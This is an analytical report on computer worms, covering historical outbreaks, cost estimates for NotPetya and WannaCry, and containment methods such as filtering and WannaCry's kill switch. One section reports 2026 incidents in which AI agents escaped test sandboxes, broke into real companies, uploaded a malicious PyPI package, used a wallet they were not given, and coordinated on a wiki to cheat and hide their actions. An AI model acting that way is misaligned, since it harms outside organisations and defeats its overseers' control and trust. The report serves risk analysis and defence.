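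The estimate for North Korea looks the most doubtful. Halstead and Righetti reason that the yearly chance of the country releasing a major worm is probably below 8 percent, because it released none from 1998 to 2009, when worms were easier to make. But after 2009, North Korea may have lacked a suitable exploit until the EternalBlue leak, in which case it used the one good opportunity it had. Halstead and Righetti mention this possibility, which would fit the experts' estimate of 57 percent better than their own estimate of 4 percent.

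### What held capable attackers back

Criminals have to think about the police, even in a country that shelters them. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners, but it arrested members of DarkSide after the group's ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, caused a diplomatic incident. BlackMatter, another ransomware group, said it avoided certain sectors for this reason. A worm's author can't choose victims so carefully, and the worm may infect machines in the country that tolerates the author.

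Worms have also been a bad way to earn money. A gang with a few rich victims can negotiate with each, but negotiating with 200,000 is impractical. The bitcoin addresses linked to WannaCry received only about $250,000, partly because of mistakes in the payment system. North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack, and later stole up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

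States fear that a worm would damage them and their allies. North Korea has less to fear than most because few of its systems are connected to the internet, but a worm could still hit China, its main trading partner. States also tolerate one another's spying far more than they tolerate destruction. The NSA spied with EternalBlue for years, and a state gives up that kind of opportunity when it puts a good exploit in a worm.

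AI could weaken this last restraint in particular, because a state gives up little by using an exploit in a worm if a model can write another for a few thousand dollars. Fear of retaliation and the risk of prosecution would remain, though neither stopped the lone hackers who released worms before 2005. Halstead and Righetti also point out that some apparent restraint by states may have been a lack of ability.

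### Worms that outran their authors

To tell whether an author lost control of a worm, we need some idea of what the author wanted. We know fairly clearly what kind of attacker released eight of the worms on the list. There is good evidence that the attackers lost control of two of these, Conficker and NotPetya, and weaker evidence for Melissa and WannaCry. The Morris worm, which predates the list, copied itself far more often than Morris intended.

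Stuxnet is also missing from Halstead and Righetti's 17, because they could not trace the claim that it did $2.9 billion of damage. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its creators wanted to damage centrifuges at one Iranian site, but they lost control of where the worm spread, and with it their secrecy. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. The creators kept control of what the worm damaged, because its payload did nothing unless it found the particular industrial equipment it was designed to attack, so the other infected computers came to little harm. They had also set the worm to stop spreading in June 2012.

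NotPetya's authors limited how it spread but not where it destroyed data, so it also did damage outside Ukraine when the networks it had entered extended there. Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx suffered serious losses, and so did firms in Russia, which Halstead and Righetti call an unforeseen side effect. They estimate about 670,000 infections in total, which would put some 170,000 outside Ukraine. The estimate is very rough because it combines one source's count for Ukraine with a security company's estimate, published on the day of the attack, that Ukraine had 75 percent of the infections.

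A Ukrainian criminal group built Conficker to assemble a botnet, but the worm infected millions of machines, far more than the group had wanted. Its spread drew so much attention from security researchers around the world that the worm was "too hot to use", and the group never launched a significant attack with it.

Melissa's author said that the damage was accidental, but as a defendant he had a reason to say so. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who found WannaCry's kill switch, thinks the flaws in its code show that it got out before its authors meant to release it. The flaws could equally be the result of haste, since the number of vulnerable machines was shrinking. If Hutchins is right, WannaCry was an unfinished program that escaped, which would make it the nearest precedent among the major worms for what happened at AI companies in 2026.

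### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day. They then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that the breach went unnoticed for more than a week. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the agents gained unauthorized access to outside companies but that none left OpenAI's network.

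The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations during security tests. The company later found a fourth, from January. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

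In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It first needed an email account, and tried to find money for a phone number to register one before finding a free provider. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

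Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

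Anthropic says nothing replicated in the first three cases, and the fourth also involved a single copy of the model. The PyPI package came closest to a worm. Like Shai-Hulud, it used a public registry to get onto strangers' machines and steal credentials, but Anthropic describes no attempt by Claude to make it spread further.

In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. It still took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

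OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and the company learned of many of them months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, a model looking for research data got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. Both models raised the question of permission or ethics in their written reasoning and then went ahead, but neither copied itself.

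Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki for programmers as a message board since May, trading ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on a site that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed a day after the Reuters report that its agents had used wikis this way.

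No model copied itself there either, but the messages did persist. When the site's moderator began to delete pages in June, the agents made backups, and some discussed how to preserve messages after the agents that wrote them had shut down. Text written by one agent could therefore influence others, as in a prompt worm. But there is no sign that reading a message made an agent post the same text elsewhere, which is how a worm grows.

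### How far the comparison holds

People have misjudged how far both worms and AI agents could reach. The people who released NotPetya seem not to have considered how far a Ukrainian office's network might extend, and Anthropic and its testing partner thought their machines were offline. A worm carries on after such a mistake because it can only follow the rules in its code, but an agent can notice evidence that something is wrong and stop, as Anthropic's research model did.

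But an agent can't be relied on to stop. Anthropic reran that model from various points in its record and found that it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. In July the company blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup, but by September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that favored finishing the task and were willing to cause harm to do so. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

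An agent may fail in some runs and not in others, whereas every copy of the Morris worm followed the same rules. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Those models always wrote first that the setting was simulated, so they may behave differently on the real internet.

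A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect even rare failures to happen. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, about one in 23,500. That search missed the January case, so the true rate was higher, though a later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Halstead and Righetti's model leaves out such failures because it multiplies an attacker's ability by the attacker's willingness, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic was willing to attack.

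The restraints on human attackers work poorly here too. An agent can't be imprisoned, and it has no country to protect from retaliation or criminal career to lose. Developers risk their reputations and legal liability, so they have a reason to isolate and monitor their tests, but they can respond to failures only if they notice them. The two organizations that Anthropic first reached had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. Conficker's owners, by contrast, gave up their botnet because so many people were watching it.

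Instructions can partly substitute for deterrence. When researchers added clues that the attack on the real company was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Training can have the opposite effect. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner quoted by Forlini, thinks OpenAI's automated graders probably missed successful cheating and rewarded it, which would have made further cheating more likely. If he is right, the error is in the scoring, and a programmer can't fix it by finding and correcting a line of code.

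In principle, a state could aim an adaptive AI worm more precisely than NotPetya, which had no way to check whose network it had entered. A model could examine each machine and leave alone those outside the target country. But Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name matched that of a fictional target, and Mythos 5 misread clear evidence about where it was. To stay within its limits, a worm that relied on a model's judgment would need the model to be right on every machine, with nobody there to correct it.

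## What worm attacks cost

NotPetya did more damage outside Ukraine than its creators seem to have planned. Economists have studied its cost more closely than that of any other worm, but estimates of the total still range from $850 million to $17 billion, partly because of poor data and partly because of disagreement about what to count.

### What a damage figure counts

Halstead and Righetti count direct and indirect costs but leave out geopolitical and national-security effects. Direct costs fall on the organizations that a worm infects, and include cleaning or replacing machines, business lost while systems are down, and legal payouts. Indirect costs fall on firms and people outside those organizations, such as a factory waiting for parts that an infected shipping company can't deliver.

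Adding up these losses can overstate the cost to society. If a shipping company can't take bookings for a week, some of its customers go to a rival, whose gain offsets part of the loss. Other sales are only delayed. Cleanup is a pure loss, because nobody gets back the hours spent reinstalling software.

Dollar totals also don't show who suffers most. Income per person in Ukraine in 2017 was 10 to 20 times lower than in the other countries NotPetya hit. Halstead and Righetti therefore think it plausible that Ukrainians bore most of the harm to welfare, though most of the financial losses were elsewhere.

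### Why the early figures are unreliable

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Computer Viruses* (2003), the record of a subcommittee hearing that November, contains several estimates of what the 2003 email worm SoBig cost. The subcommittee's chairman put the damage from one version, SoBig.F, at over $500 million. Another congressman said SoBig had cost at least $3 billion. Halstead and Righetti found figures as high as $30 billion in the same record.

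*Testimony of Richard D. Pethia* attributes the lowest of these numbers to Business Week and other media reports, and says it covers lost productivity, wasted hours, lost sales and extra bandwidth. Pethia ran the emergency response team that the Defense Department had set up after the Morris worm, so if he had to rely on media reports, better numbers probably didn't exist.

The London security company mi2g published much higher estimates. Network Computing reported them as $37.1 billion for SoBig and $38.5 billion for MyDoom. Johansmeyer's list gives $65 billion and $67 billion, both about 1.75 times mi2g's figures, so it probably repeats them with an adjustment for inflation. The company never published its model, and critics said it had a financial reason to exaggerate, because large numbers attracted press and customers.

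mi2g's figures imply that the yearly damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. Over the same period, a survey of American organizations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found that losses grew 1.6-fold. As a rough check, Halstead and Righetti applied the survey's growth rate to mi2g's 1999 figure and got $4 billion for 2003, where mi2g's data gave $120 billion. They wouldn't be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

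Early figures can also be too low. Less than a month after NotPetya, Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017) reported an estimate of $850 million from Cyence, a company that assesses cyber risk for insurers. Two victims, Merck and FedEx, eventually reported combined losses of $1.07 billion. Cyence is also the source of both common figures for WannaCry, $4 billion and $8 billion. Halstead and Righetti could not find a calculation behind either.

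### NotPetya, step by step

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains how it did so, *Pirates without Borders* by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020). The three economists, all at the US Federal Reserve, first searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for companies that the worm had hit directly. They kept eight listed companies for which they also had supply-chain data.

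| Company | Reported loss | What the company described |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair costs |
| FedEx | $400 million | Lost revenue at its European subsidiary, and repairs |
| Maersk | $300 million | Lost revenue, and reinstalling 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers |
| Mondelez | $180 million | $84 million to restore its networks, the rest in lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Halted production, shipping and invoicing |
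| Nuance | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million in repairs |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Outside experts, substitute production, and other costs |
| WPP | $15 million | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully integrated |

These losses total $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues then used a commercial database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared each firm's profits before and after the attack with those of similar firms that had no link to a victim. In their example, two American firms of about the same size make medical equipment, but one ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen. If the first firm's profits fall relative to the second's after June 2017, NotPetya is the likely cause.

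The customers' yearly profits, as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. Neither suppliers nor the customers' own customers had a clear loss. Nearly all the harm fell on customers with few alternatives. Those with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss.

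Crosignani and colleagues estimate the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and call this conservative. The conversion into dollars is the weakest step. The study measured a yearly loss equal to 1.3 percent of the customers' assets. By the study's averages, those assets totaled about $9.1 trillion, so the loss would be $118 billion a year, which is far too much for a few weeks of disruption at eight suppliers. The published figure almost exactly matches 1.3 percent of the customers' combined yearly profits, which were about $560 billion. So the $7.3 billion seems to be a much smaller loss than the one the study measured, and no clear argument connects the two.

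The statistical uncertainty is also large. The 95 percent range for the drop in profits is roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points, or $0.7 billion to $14 billion when converted in the same way.

Even if the conversion is right, the total of $9.1 billion may be too high because it ignores what competitors gained. The comparison can count such a gain twice, since a rival that picks up business makes the affected firm look worse by contrast. Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, for example, said that €35 million of its sales had slipped from one quarter to the next.

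The total may also be too low, because the study excludes firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies, hospitals and private companies. Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. When Halstead and Righetti allowed for the missing victims and for Ukraine's lower incomes, the total rose to roughly $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also made a separate estimate, starting from a statement by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack had cost 0.5 percent of the country's GDP, or about $560 million. Spread over 500,000 infections, that is $1,100 each. They scaled this up for richer countries in proportion to income, so that an infection in Germany counted as 17 times as costly as one in Ukraine, and got $2.6 billion worldwide. They trust this estimate less, with good reason. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" in the article that quoted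 the minister.

Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost at about $10 billion. A former White House official had given the same figure without publishing a calculation. The evidence rules out both $850 million and $100 billion, but it is not strong enough to choose between $5 billion and $15 billion.

### WannaCry, and two bills for the same hospitals

Nobody has published a careful estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so Halstead and Righetti made two rough ones. One starts from the $9.1 billion estimate for NotPetya, which is $11.3 billion in 2023 dollars, or about $17,000 per infection. If each of WannaCry's 230,000 infections had cost as much, the total would be about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit, because NotPetya made the whole disk unreadable, whereas WannaCry encrypted mostly data files and victims could sometimes recover them.

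Their other estimate starts from the cost to England's National Health Service (NHS), for which two published figures differ by a factor of 15. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) put the cost at £5.9 million, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) at £92 million.

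Ghafur and colleagues used records of hospital activity. During the week of the attack, the 34 infected hospital trusts (the organizations that run NHS hospitals) admitted about 6 percent fewer patients than expected, based on other trusts. They also canceled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments. At least 139 of the canceled appointments were for patients with suspected cancer. The researchers priced the missing work at the rates the NHS pays for it. They found no increase in deaths in emergency departments but call this a crude measure of harm, since it would miss complications and delayed treatment.

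The Department of Health and Social Care had no such records. It assumed that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of all NHS care for a week, which came to £19 million. It added £0.5 million for computer specialists during the attack and £72 million for the cleanup that followed. The cleanup figure makes up most of the total, but the department conceded that it had only a few anecdotal reports of what organizations had spent. At the daily rate it used for the week of the attack, £72 million would pay for about 58,000 days of work. Split among the 80 most severely affected trusts, that would be one specialist working for about three years at each.

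That seems like a lot for an attack that lasted an afternoon, but £5.9 million is clearly too low as a total. It leaves out all IT costs, family doctors, and the 46 trusts disrupted without being infected. One trust, Barts Health in London, estimated its own loss at £4.8 million. The two estimates differ mostly because only one includes repair work, and the true cost probably lies between them.

Halstead and Righetti's best guess, based on the lower NHS figure, is that WannaCry cost about $1 billion worldwide, though they say this estimate depends on very subjective assumptions. If they assume instead that WannaCry cost the world the same share of its income as it cost the NHS of its budget, they get $4.4 billion from the lower NHS figure and $68 billion from the higher one. But that method must overstate the total, because the NHS was one of the worst-hit organizations anywhere. Their final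 range is $1 billion to $4 billion.

### How bad 2017 could have been

Both worms could have been much worse, for example if WannaCry had lacked its kill switch, if NotPetya had spread between networks, or if either had used flaws with no patch. Halstead and Righetti made three estimates of what the worst versions would have cost in 2017.

The first model estimates the damage WannaCry would have caused if it had no kill switch and had kept doubling every 1.2 hours. The damage would have grown from $2 billion at seven hours to $66 billion at 13 hours and $3.9 trillion at 20 hours. Halstead and Righetti call this model unreliable.

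The second estimate applies the Ukrainian minister's figure, half a percent of GDP, to the whole world, which gives about $408 billion. It is no better than the minister's figure.

Halstead and Righetti base the third estimate on a Ukrainian official's statement that NotPetya wiped a tenth of the country's computers and left half of those beyond repair. If the same had happened everywhere, 5 percent of two billion computers would have needed replacing, at an assumed $500 each. They give the total as $25 billion, but those numbers multiply to $50 billion. Both figures leave out lost business, which was most of the cost at a company like Nuance.

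Halstead and Righetti consider damage above $200 billion less plausible, and have some doubt about anything above $100 billion, for two reasons. Administrators would have disconnected and patched machines while the worm spread. Costs also don't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less.

They compare their estimates with a scenario that the insurance industry commissioned. CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), by Lloyd's of London, the University of Cambridge and a university in Singapore, describes a criminal group that hires six programmers to write a worm that avoids WannaCry's mistakes. The worm arrives as an email about a year-end bonus, encrypts the computers on the victim's network, demands $700 for each, and mails itself to the victim's contacts. In the scenario's mildest version,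 it encrypts nearly 30 million devices in 24 hours.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices it can attack | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Payload | Encrypts files | Encrypts files | Encrypts files and wipes backups |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect losses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
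| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

CyRiM presents these scenarios as stress tests, not predictions, and its published explanation leaves out much of the calculation. Dividing total losses by the number of companies infected gives about $340,000 per company in S1 and $315,000 in X1. X1's higher total therefore comes entirely from infecting more companies. Destroying the backups adds nothing to the average company's loss in this model, which is hard to believe.

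The indirect losses are less than half the direct losses in all three versions, whereas Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya's indirect losses were four times its direct losses. Part of the difference makes sense, because NotPetya's eight listed victims were big companies with many uninfected customers. In a worldwide outbreak, many of the customers would be infected too, and their losses would count as direct. But with NotPetya's ratio, S1's total would be almost $300 billion.

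Halstead and Righetti take two lessons from the scenarios. First, the cost per infected machine is about $2,800, far below their own figures of $4,000 to $17,000, so their extrapolations may be too high. Second, the worm infects tens of millions of machines, not hundreds of millions. CyRiM's researchers assumed that a worm rarely infects more than 40 percent of a company's computers, but WannaCry infected 90 percent of the systems at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, and NotPetya infected 90 percent at one Ukrainian bank.

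### The range for a worm today

For a worm released now, Halstead and Righetti use a cost range of $10 billion to $150 billion. The top is close to the middle Bashe scenario, and the bottom is about what NotPetya cost. They think the worst versions of the 2017 worms would be near the upper end of what is feasible today, because defenses have improved. Microsoft said that it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry and that Windows 10 had blocked or limited NotPetya. Newer security software also looks for suspicious behavior, such as one machine scanning a whole network, so it can catch a worm that uses an unknown flaw.

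This range is reasonable, but costs could fall outside it. CyRiM says explicitly that an attack could cost more than its worst case. At the lower end, Halstead and Righetti's own risk model uses $1 billion, not $10 billion, which allows for a worm that mostly fails, as WannaCry did. They also admit that nobody without access to classified information can say how well today's defenses would work against a new worm.

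### Why Slammer was fast and NotPetya was expensive

Slammer reached nearly all its targets within minutes but destroyed nothing, and the harm eased once network operators blocked its traffic. NotPetya reached about nine times as many machines, and it cost billions because victims couldn't get their data back.

Speed still mattered because it determined how much of a network the worm reached before anyone could act. Ukraine's postal service tried to shut down its computers when it noticed the attack, but still lost 70 percent of them. Once a worm had spread, other factors determined how much the attack cost.

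The cost of a worm attack depends partly on the payload and the number of machines the worm reaches. ILOVEYOU spread widely but did relatively little damage per machine. It infected perhaps 50 million machines, and a Business Week article in the 2003 hearing record put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, or less than $20 each. Even if the true cost was twenty times higher, it would be a small fraction of NotPetya's $17,000 per machine.

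The third factor is who the victims are. Merck, FedEx and Maersk account for three-quarters of the $1.8 billion in direct losses. Maersk lost about $6,000 for each machine it had to reinstall, over five times the average for Ukraine based on the minister's figure. The attacks on these companies were expensive partly because so many others depended on them, so customers with few other suppliers suffered most. A company's own network layout matters too. WPP, an advertising group with $42 billion in assets, lost only $15 million because its subsidiaries' systems weren't fully connected.

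### What an adaptive worm would change

NotPetya hit Merck and Maersk by accident, but an adaptive AI worm might seek out victims like them on purpose. A model that can examine a machine and work out how to enter it could probably also tell a drug maker's production server from a receptionist's laptop. The evidence for this is indirect. The experiments with AI-driven worms counted machines entered and copies made, but did not measure damage. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude models got into companies' internal systems and data, but they were looking for a hidden piece of test data, not valuable targets.

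Guan and colleagues expect worms like theirs to make small companies worth attacking, which would lower the average loss. In the Bashe scenarios, Europe has many more infected small firms than the United States but loses less money in total ($30 billion against $46 billion in S1), because a small firm earns less per day. A worm that reached a million small businesses could seriously harm their owners and still cost less in total than one that stopped a few large suppliers.

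Halstead and Righetti name three ways AI could make worms more damaging. It could reduce coding errors, help people who want broad destruction, and find flaws that have no patch. They are discussing ordinary worms that people write with AI's help, but fewer coding errors could make adaptive worms more damaging too.

Fewer errors wouldn't always mean more damage. WannaCry would have done far more harm without its kill switch. But the worm also couldn't identify which victims had paid, which lost its creators money and left paying victims without a reliable way to get their files back. In the Bashe scenario, the criminals can identify who has paid, and some hospitals recover by paying.

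In experiments, the Toronto worm often wrote faulty code, but its mistakes did less to stop it than WannaCry's kill switch, which was the same in every copy. When one copy of the Toronto worm failed, another could try again. Every copy would still share any flaw in the program that directs the model.

The best evidence on what raises a worm's cost concerns the variety of machines it can enter. In the Bashe scenario, letting the worm attack a second operating system and raising its infection rates nearly doubled the estimated cost, from $85 billion to $159 billion. The Toronto worm can already enter a variety of machines, though only on a network with planted weaknesses.

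An adaptive worm lacks speed. In the hypothetical Bashe attack, a worm infects 30 million devices in a day. At the Toronto worm's average pace of one doubling every 1.2 to 1.6 days, reaching that number from a single machine would take 30 to 40 days, even if it never ran short of targets or GPUs. An author could program the payload to wait until the worm had spread widely, as Halstead and Righetti point out, but the worm would have to stay hidden all that time.

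However, a worm would not need to infect millions of machines to be expensive. Starting from one machine and spreading at the Toronto pace, it would take 15 to 20 days to infect about 4,900 computers, which was a tenth of Maersk's total, though the median time for a company to notice an intrusion is ten days. The worms that researchers have built so far are therefore much closer to being capable of a ruinous attack on one large company than of a worldwide outbreak.

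## How outbreaks were contained

Most of the evidence on stopping worms comes from conventional ones, which defenders have fought with methods that need anywhere from seconds to years to work. The fast methods help only if defenders installed them before the outbreak, and the slow ones mostly limit what a worm can do after it has spread.

### Limits and filters that need no people

The fastest defense is a limit that is already in force when the worm arrives. In 2002 Williamson, a researcher at HP, proposed that every computer restrict how often it contacts machines that are new to it. Most people would hardly notice, because they keep returning to the same few servers, whereas a worm looking for targets constantly contacts new addresses. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) suggested that such limits could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer had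 them. Growth would still be exponential, but Code Red infections would have taken hours to double, which might have given administrators time to act. Slammer infections would still have doubled within a minute or two, too fast for anyone to respond.

*Internet Quarantine* mainly simulates two ways to contain a worm. A blacklist blocks all traffic from the addresses of infected machines. A content filter blocks traffic containing a signature, a piece of data characteristic of the worm. The paper counts a method as fully effective if, in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks, no more than 1 percent of vulnerable hosts were infected after 24 hours. It avoids averages because a worm that finds a few targets early by luck spreads much faster than usual. Four hours into an unopposed outbreak, the worm had infected 55 percent of its targets on average, but at least 80 percent in the fastest 5 percent of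 outbreaks.

Against a worm like Code Red, the blacklist had to reach every host within 20 minutes of each new infection. In the epidemic equation, 360,000 vulnerable hosts and 10 tries a second give a K of about 3 per hour, so an infected host finds a new victim every 20 minutes on average. If the block takes effect sooner than that, each infected host infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. The content filter could be delayed by two hours, because one signature blocks every copy of the worm, including copies on machines nobody has identified yet.

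| Tries per second | Share of hosts infected after a day | Time to block addresses | Time to filter content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code Red) | At most 1 percent | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | At most 10 percent | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | At most 10 percent | About 12 seconds, by the formula | 2 minutes |

These times assume that every computer on the internet applies the filter at once. More realistic simulations used a map of the networks that made up the internet on the day Code Red spread. With a two-hour reaction and filters at the edge of three-quarters of all customer networks, a worm like Code Red infected more than a quarter of its targets. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5 percent of targets, because most traffic passes through at least one of those providers.

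Even filtering by the 100 largest providers failed to contain a worm ten times as fast. The filters covered about 99 percent of the paths between vulnerable hosts, but the worm spread along the rest and reached at least 18 percent of its targets even if the filters switched on in under a second. The simulation also favored the defenders by assuming that somebody had noticed the worm and written a correct signature.

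Slammer, released a few months before the paper appeared, had fewer targets than the simulated worms but tried addresses far faster. By the formula, it spread as fast as a worm trying about 830 addresses a second among 360,000 hosts. To contain it, a filter would have had to be running everywhere within about two minutes.

### Filters and disconnection by hand

People took about an hour to respond to Slammer. Its packets all went to port 1434, a numbered channel that Microsoft's database software used and few other programs needed, so many networks dropped everything sent to that port. Moore and colleagues call this an ideal case for filtering, because almost all the traffic the networks lost came from the worm. A worm that attacked web servers or the system that looks up internet addresses would have used a port that everyone needs, and blocking that port could have done more harm than the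 worm.

Even in this ideal case, the filters relieved the congestion but came too late to limit the spread. The researchers also noted that Slammer was easy to find only because it kept sending. If it had stopped after ten minutes and stayed on 75,000 machines, defenders would have needed hours or days to recognize the attack, and might never have found some of the infected machines.

Code Red attacked web servers, so some sites blocked all incoming web traffic. This protected their machines but took their public websites offline. Others used a feature of Cisco's network equipment to drop only the requests containing the worm's text. According to *Internet Quarantine*, these measures gave parts of the internet some protection but did not stop the worm.

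Unplugging a machine or a whole network is the bluntest method, and it works on any worm if done in time. It came too late for Ukraine's postal service during NotPetya. Someone must also be willing to disconnect the machine, and the owner of an infected home computer often doesn't know anything is wrong. In 2010 Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that internet providers disconnect such machines, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, noted that the idea wasn't new, because existing products already kept unpatched computers off private networks.

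### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry began to spread at about 08:00 UTC on May 12, 2017. That afternoon, Marcus Hutchins of Kryptos Logic, who wrote under the name MalwareTech, saw reports of ransomware at hospitals across the UK. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how he ran a sample of the program, saw it look up a web address that nobody owned, and registered the address.

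Registering the WannaCry address was routine. Infected machines often contact an address for instructions, and a defender who owns that address can direct it to a sinkhole, a server that counts the machines and keeps their controllers from reaching them. Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was therefore bound to register the WannaCry address.

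Each new copy of WannaCry tried to connect to the address and shut down if it got an answer, rather than using the address to get instructions. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy way to avoid analysis. Some laboratories that study malware answer every lookup, even for an address that doesn't exist, so an answer would indicate that the program was running in a laboratory. Necurs, another malicious program, looks up five random addresses for this purpose. WannaCry looked up the same one every time, so once Hutchins owned it, new copies everywhere shut down as they would have in a laboratory.

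Marcus Hutchins stopped the WannaCry worm six or seven hours after the outbreak began by registering a web address found in its code, but he didn't know he had stopped it for more than three hours. A colleague who read the code told him that registering the address had triggered the encryption, while a researcher at another company posted that it had stopped the worm. Hutchins ran the sample again and nothing happened. When he blocked its connection to the address and ran it once more, it encrypted his test machine.

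The kill switch stopped WannaCry from encrypting files but left the machines vulnerable. The worm still broke into unpatched computers, but it quit when the kill-switch address responded, so their owners saw nothing wrong. Any company whose firewall blocked the address as suspicious put its machines back at risk. Attackers also tried to knock the sinkhole offline with floods of traffic, some of it from the Mirai botnet. If they had succeeded, WannaCry would have begun to encrypt files again.

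Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) explains the company's estimate that 14 to 16 million infections, including reinfections, were averted over about two weeks. The company recorded roughly 727,000 distinct internet addresses that probably belonged to victims. It inferred the larger number from how often each address contacted the kill switch, after allowing for machines that restart one to three times a day. A month after the outbreak, Neino told the US Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (2017) that the kill switch had stopped 60 million attempts against at least 10 to 15 million systems.

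The count of attempts is probably sound, but the count of machines is much less reliable. Neino mentioned one American hospital that produced about 275,000 attempts in two days, far more than the number of computers it could have had. The company's figure for machines hit before the switch also rose, from a few hundred thousand in May to between 1 and 2 million in June. The 727,000 addresses may be too low or too high as a count of machines, because many computers in a large organization can share one address and a home computer can use several. They still suggest that the switch protected more machines than the roughly 230,000 the worm had already reached.

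Hutchins immediately warned that the worm's creators could remove the check and release it again. Within days somebody released a version with a different address. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered the new address on May 15, when about one machine a second was contacting it. Kryptos Logic suspected that a copycat with basic skills had merely edited the original program. A version with no check would have been as easy to make, but by then most organizations were patching or had closed the port.

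### Patching during an outbreak, and Welchia

Patching is a lasting remedy for a worm that depends on one flaw, but it takes days or weeks. During Code Red, most hosts took 16 days to patch the flaw, and thousands were still vulnerable six weeks later. Microsoft sped up patching during WannaCry by releasing a patch for Windows XP and other versions it no longer supported.

Welchia was a worm written to speed up the cleanup of another worm, Blaster. It appeared on August 18, 2003, a week after Blaster, and broke into Windows machines through the same flaw or a second one in Microsoft's web server. On each machine it deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It was set to delete itself at the start of 2004.

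Welchia caused trouble because it spread like any other worm. To find machines, each copy sent out streams of pings, small packets that test whether a computer is there, and on many networks these used more capacity than Blaster had. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in system, the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps and, in September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. It also patched and restarted computers without their owners' permission, and administrators had to remove it just as they had removed Blaster.

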